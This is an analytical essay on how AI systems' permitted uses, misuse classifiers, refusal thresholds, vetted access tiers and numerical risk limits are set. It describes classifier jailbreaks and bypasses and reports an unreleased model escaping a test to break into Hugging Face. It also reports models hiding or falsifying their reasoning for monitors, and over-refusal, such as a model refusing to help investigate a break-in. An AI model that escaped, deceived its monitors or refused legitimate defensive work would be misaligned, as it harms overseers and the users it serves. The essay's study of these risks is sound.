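An envelope gives no protection if the system cannot detect that it has left the envelope, or detects this but continues anyway. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding. It then recalled its driving software, affecting up to 3,791 systems (NHTSA, 2026).

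The new restriction replaced a judgement the car had to make at the water's edge with one the company could make beforehand from forecasts and maps. Wherever possible, developers should define an envelope by things that ordinary software can check in advance, such as the date, the location or the payee. This usually excludes some safe cases too, as when a flood warning rules out an area where most roads are dry.

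Handing control back can fail when the person is not ready. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers under no time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. The UN regulation's ten seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers, so the car must also be able to stop by itself. The bill-paying assistant has the same problem if it returns a doubtful bill an hour before the deadline, while the user is asleep. It should return the bill early, or the developer should make sure a late payment does little harm.

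People also use systems outside their permitted conditions. A clinic might scan a patient who is 19, or who already has symptoms, because no specialist is available. The trial figures then provide little evidence about how well the device works for that patient, even if it is accurate. Instructions and training videos only prevent such use if people follow them, so a technical lock, such as a Level 3 driving system that does not start on an ordinary street, is more reliable. But a stricter lock also blocks some uses that would have been worth the risk, such as an imperfect scan for a patient who may otherwise go unscreened.

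A restriction fails most slowly through a series of small extensions, each of which looks much like the last. Doubts compound across extensions as they do over the turns of a conversation, so a company that is 95% sure of each of ten independent extensions has only about a 60% chance of being right about all of them. Waymo gathered evidence before it opened freeways to the public, but its difficulties suggest that evidence for a new kind of road has to cover the rare conditions found there. Developers can guard against gradual widening by going back to the original list of conditions at each extension and recording which evidence covers each one.

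### General-purpose models

All these envelopes belong to systems with a definite job. A general-purpose language model can write a poem, diagnose an illness or find a flaw in a bank's software. Nobody can list everything people will ask of it, so a critic may conclude that the method fails at the first step. The model also cannot reliably tell a permitted use from a forbidden one, since a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a drug. If the developer has released the model's weights, anyone can run it without the developer's restrictions.

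Regulators could license particular uses of a general model rather than the model itself. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for one disease, one group of patients and one camera, and a regulator could treat a product built on a general model in the same way. Utah lets an AI system write new prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of treatments. Cashfree let AI agents use its wallet for household bills before other purchases. In each case, somebody can list the conditions of use and collect evidence for them, whatever else the underlying model can do.

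Restrictions enforced by outside institutions work best where a system can cause harm only through something people already control, such as a pharmacy, a bank or a public road. A pharmacy, for example, can refuse a prescription from an unlicensed system. These restrictions work badly when the system's output is itself harmful, such as instructions for a weapon or code for a cyberattack, because the user needs no further permission to receive it. In those cases, the developer has to limit what the model will answer and who may use its strongest abilities.

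Licensing each use also takes a lot of testing. If a model underlies 200 licensed products and each product needs 3,000 graded cases after an update, every update requires 600,000 graded cases. Regulators could reserve licences for uses with serious consequences and accept weaker evidence elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act already combines requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, with separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models.

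## Setting safeguards and access for frontier models

Developers limit what frontier models will answer by training them to decline some requests and by using misuse classifiers. A misuse classifier is a smaller AI model that reads a conversation and scores how likely it is to involve a particular harm, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. If the score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, which is called over-refusal.

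Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that a classifier blocks can be legitimate even when it seldom makes a mistake. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks about 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one that arrives. More generally, if a share b of requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks a share d of those and a share f of the legitimate ones, then

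legitimate requests blocked per harmful request blocked = f(1 − b) / (d × b)

Here is an invented example of a service that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate per harmful request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 2,000 | 25 |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 105 |
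| Low | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,010 |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold blocks four more harmful requests a day, but also 90,000 more legitimate ones, or 22,500 for each harmful request blocked. That might be worth it when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but hardly when it is for help with a scam email.

The number of harmful requests blocked in a test is also a reliable guide only if real attackers behave like those in the test. Real attackers can adapt after a refusal, so developers test their classifiers on fixed examples and also pay people to attack them.

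### Refusal rates of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

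A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how much compute each design uses relative to the first.

| Design | Real traffic refused | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
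| One check that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 28% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The third design needs little compute because its first stage passes only about 10% of traffic to the second. The first stage doesn't refuse anything by itself, so its developers could set it to flag far more requests than users would accept having refused. In the final version, the first stage is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes, which adds almost no compute. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines both stages' scores. The two stages tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks at the same refusal rate.

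Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement. Their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The 2025 figure also counted conversations, while theirs counts individual queries. At 0.05%, a service with a billion queries a day would still refuse 500,000 of them.

The testers' results are statistical evidence rather than proof. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One such attack in 198,000 attempts on the new design shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 42,000. That limit is higher than the oldest design's observed rate of one in 53,000. If the two designs were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of a result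 this favourable to the new one. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but testers learn from one attempt to the next.

The results for the third design depended heavily on who did the testing. Nobody in its bounty programme, which paid testers for successful attacks, found one attack that got answers to all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a safeguard on most forbidden questions in a field, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

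OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier identifies those about dangerous subjects such as biology, and a slower one then examines them.

### A wide safety margin

Anthropic set its classifiers much more strictly when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If the classifiers flagged 0.1% of queries at random, about 5% of 50-query sessions would include a flag.

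Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", an attack that only slightly misleads the classifier is likely to unlock something harmless. A wider margin protects better against such attacks but also blocks more ordinary work.

Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This safeguard works only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help itself.

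Anthropic at first blocked almost all requests about biology. Harmful and beneficial work can look the same, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic blocked the request but acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The drawbacks of releasing it earlier therefore fell mostly on biologists, while other users got the model sooner.

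Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards several times.

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | New cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| August 2026 | Rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
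| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer requests blocked in early tests |

The August change made the classifier better at telling ordinary medical questions from dangerous research. The September change was partly a decision to permit more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the reduction to letting the model find vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them.

Blocking fewer requests is an improvement in safety terms only if the classifier still catches as many harmful ones. Anthropic reports that it checked that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Neither description gives a miss rate, so outsiders can't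 calculate how much safety, if any, the company gave up to allow more use.

### One model with two levels of access

A developer can also vary the safeguards by user. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

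Vetting works by lowering the share of harmful requests. Suppose one in 100 strangers who ask for a working exploit means harm, compared with one in 10,000 vetted security professionals. Answering 10,000 such requests from strangers would help 100 attackers, the same number as answering a million from professionals. Vetted users also gain more from looser safeguards, because the classifier is trained to block the kind of work they do every day.

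Safeguards can have little effect on other users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. In September, the gap on a coding benchmark was larger, with 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. These averages don't reflect the effect on a virologist or a security tester, who may find most of a day's work blocked.

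A developer can set several levels of access between the public's and that of its least restricted users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security teams. A separate programme for life scientists loosens the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which partly replaces blocking with monitoring. Monitoring is slower than blocking, so it may detect a stolen account or a dishonest employee only after the model has helped the person misusing it.

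Vetting makes the same two kinds of mistake as a classifier. It can admit an attacker with a convincing application and exclude a small hospital that has no time to apply. A developer can reach some of the excluded users with a product that does one job. For example, Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. The customer benefits from the model's abilities but cannot use it for other tasks.

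Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI gives some vetted users access that the public doesn't get. In June 2026, it limited a new model to customers that the US government had approved.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to submit models for review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted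 partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Some in the industry had expected a period longer than 30 days, according to PBS. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version of the order because he feared it would slow American companies down.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, it received a directive that relied on export controls instead of the new order. The directive barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

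The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and transparent process set out in law.

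In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed.

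These findings suggest that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they don't rule out a worse bypass. Before the launch, an outside bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

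On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than a classifier.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing who got access "company by company", without a law or oversight.

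The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

Part of the dispute arose because nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic had aimed to make attacks either narrow or expensive, but that goal didn't set a limit on harm against which a new bypass could be judged. It has started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real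 attack, and how easily they could find it.

### Whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter against the June restrictions, arguing that cutting off access would slow the people who find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, gives the example of Mozilla, which used an earlier Mythos model to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in a single version of Firefox.

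Companies' own safeguards draw a similar complaint. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, describes what happened after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. Attackers can choose such a model from the start, so in Bianco's view they face no penalty. Bianco proposes that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a less restricted one ready.

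The labs reply that the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work to limit misuse by malicious users, and verified defenders can apply for more access. The company also says it has reduced false alarms, though it still sends requests for exploits and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to weaker models.

The complaint is stronger when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a freely available model can analyse a piece of malware, refusing to do so delays the defender and barely affects the attacker. But when only the newest model can find a certain kind of flaw, restricting it keeps that ability from attackers and gives vetted defenders time to fix the flaw first. That advantage shrinks as open models improve, so a classifier set correctly at launch can become too strict within months, even if it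 makes no more mistakes than before.

Verified access resolves the complaint only for teams that applied before they needed it. A hospital under attack can't wait for a company to review its application. The executive order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

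The most restrictive access policy is to keep a model inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate, who described the models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

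Keeping a model internal removes nearly all the risk of public misuse, unless someone steals it. It does much less to prevent harm the model causes by itself. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI was testing it with its guardrails removed. A misuse classifier is designed to judge users' requests, so it may not stop a model that pursues something nobody asked for.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees fear that executives will put profits first.

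Those who would stop training can also cite researchers who told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about behaviour in use, whether public or internal. Running such a model only inside the company would expose fewer people to it but would not show that it is safe.

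The public can benefit from a model it cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A computer can check such a proof, but most other work is harder to check. A company that used an internal model to write its own software or train its next model would need to limit the model's tools, permissions and network access at least as strictly as it would for a released model, because no outside user would notice a failure.

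## Rules for choosing the operating point

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed over Fable 5, they had no agreed rule for how much risk was too much. Nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety have used such rules for decades. Different rules can lead to different settings for the same system, so we will compare them on an invented system with three settings, where each completed task is worth 1.

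| Setting | Tasks accepted | Harm per accepted task | Net value if a harm costs 10 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0 | −9 |
| B | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The last three columns are averages over every task that arrives, and they treat a declined task as worth nothing.

### Weighing harm against the value of acting

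Let v be the value of a completed task, L the cost of a harm, and p the chance that the system causes one. Acting is worth v − pL on average and declining is worth nothing, so the system should act when

pL < v

If a task is worth 1 and a harm is worth −100, the system should take every task with less than a 1% chance of harm. Chow's reject option uses the same comparison, but with a penalty for declining instead of the value of the task.

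A developer with only three settings can compare their value per task received:

- A: 1 − 0.01L
- B: 0.8 − 0.0008L
- C: 0.4 − 0.00004L

Let L be the loss from one harm. Settings A and B are equally good when 0.2 = 0.0092L, so A is best when L is below about 22. B and C are equally good when 0.4 = 0.00076L, so B is best when L is between about 22 and 526, and C is best from there up to 10,000. Above 10,000, even C does more harm than good, and the developer should switch the system off.

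The 20% of tasks that A accepts and B declines each have a 4.6% chance of harm, well above A's average of 1%. A developer who looked only at that average might keep using A until one harm outweighed the benefit of 100 tasks, long after B had become the better choice.

The hard part is putting a number on L. Unlike a wrong payment, a death or a cyberattack on a hospital has no obvious cost. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses expected harm to derive common limits for cyber and biological misuse. For automated AI research, it uses the observed rate of AI progress instead.

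Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also objects that a rule of this kind puts no upper limit on risk (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001). If each task were worth 100 instead of 1, the cost rule would favour A until a harm cost about 2,200, even if the people harmed got none of the benefit.

### Fixed caps

A cap limits the risk regardless of the benefit. With a cap of one harm per 1,000 accepted tasks, the developer would choose B, the setting that accepts the most tasks within that limit. With a cap of one in 2,000, the developer would have to choose C and give up half of B's tasks, even if each harm were very minor.

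HSE bases caps on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection. These are some of the usual numbers:

| Field | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | 1 in 1,000 a year | A worker's risk of death |
| British public | 1 in 10,000 a year | The risk of death imposed on a person in society's wider interest |
| Major British industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills 50 or more people |
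| American nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 a year | Damage to the reactor core |
| American nuclear reactors | 1 in 100,000 a year | A large early release of radioactive material |
| Airliners | 1 in a billion flight hours | Each type of catastrophic system failure |

The British limits grew out of a debate about nuclear power. In 1988, in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a comparison of nuclear and other risks. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people comes from industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

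According to *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the two reactor limits stand in for limits on deaths because a designer can calculate the chance of core damage more easily than the number of people it would kill.

The aviation limit began with Concorde. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that British officials in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, or one per 10 million flight hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 types of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each type to one per billion flight hours.

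AI developers could divide up a total limit in the same way. Most of these limits apply to a person or a site over a year, whereas the example gives each setting's harm rate per task. If the harm were death, a person who relied on setting C for ten accepted tasks a year would face an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the British limit for the public. Developers of frontier models often have no numerical limit to divide. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes companies' thresholds as largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon.

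Regulators require more than meeting a numerical risk limit. The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Meeting the one-in-a-billion limit also does not satisfy its rules if experience suggests the failure can happen. Most British industries do far better than the limits. The death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, so a cap of 1 in 1,000 alone would have allowed it to rise about twentyfold.

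### No worse than people

Suppose people doing the same tasks cause harm in 1 of every 200 tasks. If the system must not cause harm more often than they do, A fails and B and C pass, so the developer would choose B because it is more useful than C.

European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB (its French initials), under which a new system may pose no more risk than the best existing one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly look at marginal risk, the difference in risk from a baseline, but they choose different baselines, and human performance is only one of them.

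The baseline can determine the result. If careful professionals cause harm in only 1 of 2,000 tasks, B fails and C passes. A baseline that is updated as new models are released can also allow risk to grow. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from those already available, ten releases could multiply that risk by 2.6.

The error rates for people and the system must also cover the same tasks. B declines the 20% of tasks that are hardest for it, while the human error rate of 1 in 200 covers all tasks. If people also rarely make mistakes on the remaining 80%, B could have an error rate below 1 in 200 and still make more mistakes than people would on the tasks it accepts.

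### As low as reasonably practicable

A British rule requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would take a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. The rule, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), goes back to a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

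The British rule is stricter than the cost rule. Suppose a harm costs 200. Moving from B to C gives up tasks worth 0.4 and prevents harm worth 0.152, so the sacrifice is 2.6 times the benefit. The developer would stay at B under the cost rule, but the British rule requires a move to C unless a ratio of 2.6 counts as gross disproportion. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, but it requires a higher ratio when the risk is larger. If only a ratio above 3 counted, the developer would have to move from A to B once a harm cost about 7, and from B to C once it cost about 175.

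In most cases, HSE avoids the calculation by comparing an employer's measures with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, so the employer has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice directly. HSE says that a stricter standard does not bind everyone just because a few companies have adopted it. By that reasoning, one AI company's use of an unusually strict classifier would not by itself oblige its competitors to match it. HSE also accepts looser controls if good evidence shows that a risk is smaller than people thought.

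HSE combines this rule with upper limits on risk, which it does not allow employers to exceed except in exceptional circumstances. Below those limits, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Once the risk of death is below about one in a million a year, HSE usually requires no further reduction unless one is reasonably practicable. In 2025, HSE was republishing this framework and had no plans to change its principles.

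For 50 years, American nuclear plants and hospitals have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed keeping the limits but dropping the duty to go below them. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the commission would replace that duty with set measures that become stricter as doses approach the limits. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove ambiguity. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the commission was still preparing the change in late August.

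The old duty is based on a model in which even small doses carry some risk. When nobody knows what level is safe, a cap may be set too high, and a duty to keep reducing the risk partly makes up for that. In the example, a cap of 1 in 100 alone would let the developer use A forever, even if switching to B had almost no downside.

### Counting the tasks that people do instead

So far, a declined task has been worth nothing and has harmed nobody. Now suppose a person does each one. If people cause harm in 1 of 200 tasks, the total harm per task under B is

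0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0018

Under C it is 0.0030, because people do 60% of the work. As with the bill-paying assistant, the strictest setting is not the safest overall.

That result depends on how well people do the declined tasks. The table also includes a case where people still cause harm in 0.5% of all tasks, but in 0.05% of the tasks B accepts and 2.3% of the tasks it declines.

| Setting | Total harm per task, if people are equally reliable on all tasks | Total harm per task, if people are better at the easier ones |
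|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| A | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| B | 0.0018 | 0.0054 |
| C | 0.0030 | 0.0048 |

In the last column, C is the safest and B is worse than having no AI system, although B's harm rate is a fifth of the overall human rate. A developer therefore needs to measure how people perform on the particular tasks each setting would leave to them.

The cost rule changes too. If a person would do the task at a cost of c and with a chance h of causing harm, the system should act when

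p < h + c/L

However severe the harm, this limit never falls below h, because a stricter limit would send tasks to people who are more likely than the system to cause that harm.

When an AI system declines a task, sometimes nobody does it, or the user turns to a less careful system. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads factories to use a more dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues state that their Predictor's guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and that a developer needs a separate analysis where declining has its own risks.

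### The case for precaution

The cost rule works best when the developer knows the probabilities, can put a price on the harm, and can charge that price to whoever gets the benefit. None of these conditions holds for a possible catastrophe. A United Nations conference declared in 1992 that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. HSE applies this precautionary principle when it has good reason to think serious harm might occur but the evidence is too uncertain to assess the risk with confidence.

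Weighing a task's value against its expected loss can be useless when the probability of harm is uncertain. Suppose a task is worth 1, a harm would be a loss of 10,000, and experts put its chance somewhere between one in a million and one in 1,000. The expected loss is then between 0.01 and 10, so the rule supports acting at the low end and declining at the high end. In such cases, HSE constructs credible scenarios, up to the worst possible one, and regulates as if they were true. For instance, it can treat a suspected carcinogen as a proven one. This is close to the cautious guardrail that acts on the most pessimistic plausible theory.

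A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a system but cannot undo a catastrophe. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 10 a year for the next ten years, with a 5% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 in harm. Releasing it now is worth 100 − 50 = 50, so it passes the cost rule. But if a year of study would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous, waiting is worth 95% of 90, or 85.5. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 40. Waiting is better if the study would detect more than about 22% of dangerous systems. The UK government's principles for managing risks to the public similarly combine precaution with a plan to revisit decisions as knowledge changes.

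The cost rule also ignores consent. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so it would approve a task that benefits its user by 1 and harms strangers by 0.5, even if the strangers never agreed to it. Britain's limit on risk to the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help with ordinary accidents, but no company could compensate everyone after a catastrophe.

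Precaution can also go too far. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a negligible chance of it overwhelms the rest of a risk assessment. The paper's proposed remedy, "as low as reasonably practicable", works only if the developer first treats the loss as finite, because no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate to an infinite loss. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. The developer can compare that figure with the sacrifice, though it leaves out future generations, whom many people would want to count.

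### The case for use

Declining can also cause deaths, though the victims are usually harder to identify. HSE observes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more through light, heat and life-support machines.

Suppose a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and a strict biology classifier delays it by a month. About 830 people would die because of the delay. The delay is still justified if the classifier removes a one-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak that would kill a million people, but not if it removes a one-in-10,000 chance. People who share the same values could still disagree about the classifier, because nobody can measure that probability well.

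Refusals can also weaken defence, as when Hugging Face's usual model refused to help the company investigate a break-in. One refusal during an attack can do a company more harm than a hundred blocked harmless questions on an ordinary day.

Even collecting the evidence on driverless cars involves some deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 120 deaths over that distance, while driverless cars would cause about 96 if they were 20% safer and about 144 if they were 20% worse. If none of those miles were allowed until the improvement was proven, the proof could never be collected, which is a good reason to expand use in stages.

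According to the OECD, critics of the precautionary principle also complain that people interpret it inconsistently and that it can stifle innovation. HSE's two conditions partly address the first complaint by requiring evidence or a sound theory of how the harm could happen.

However, the benefit to count is only what the looser setting adds over the stricter one, and supporters of wider use can overstate it. For example, a strict setting may delay a cure by a month rather than prevent it, and vetted researchers may get most of the benefit without public access.

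### Facts that would change the decision

Someone who favours precaution should accept a looser setting if people doing the tasks the system declines cause more harm than the system would. The case for a strict setting is also weaker if operators can detect the harm and reverse it before it spreads, or if attackers can get the same help from a freely available model. Delay is much less useful if further study is unlikely to reveal a danger.

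Someone who favours wider use should still accept a stricter setting if the system could credibly cause irreversible harm and a short study could test for it. A net benefit is also a weak defence of a looser setting if the benefits go to paying customers and the risk falls on people who never chose to use the system. The case for public access weakens further if vetted users already produce most of the cures or security fixes.

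Even with all these facts, people would still disagree on some questions, such as how to compare a death the system causes with one it fails to prevent. Developers should state their position on such questions separately from their estimates of risk.

### Reporting the whole curve

If a developer publishes only the setting it chose, outsiders cannot judge the alternatives. The developer in the example could publish the following after testing each setting on 3,000 accepted tasks, if the results matched the true rates as closely as possible.

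| Setting | Tasks accepted | Harms found | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Total harm per task with people as fallback | Best setting if a harm costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30 | 1.4% | 0.0100 | Less than 22 |
| B | 80% | 3 | 0.26% | 0.0018 | 22 to 526 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0.10% | 0.0030 | 526 to 10,000 |

The last column treats declined tasks as worthless and harmless, as the first calculation did. Readers who weigh harm differently can use it to find the setting they prefer. The upper bounds show how much of the comparison the evidence supports. C's true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, but the test supports only an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, and showing the lower rate would take about 30,000 tasks without a harm. The developer should also publish separate curves for important groups of users and tasks.

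Harms of different sizes need another kind of curve. HSE uses FN-curves, which plot the estimated frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose one system kills one person every ten years, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Both cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, and only the FN-curve would show that the second exceeds HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more.

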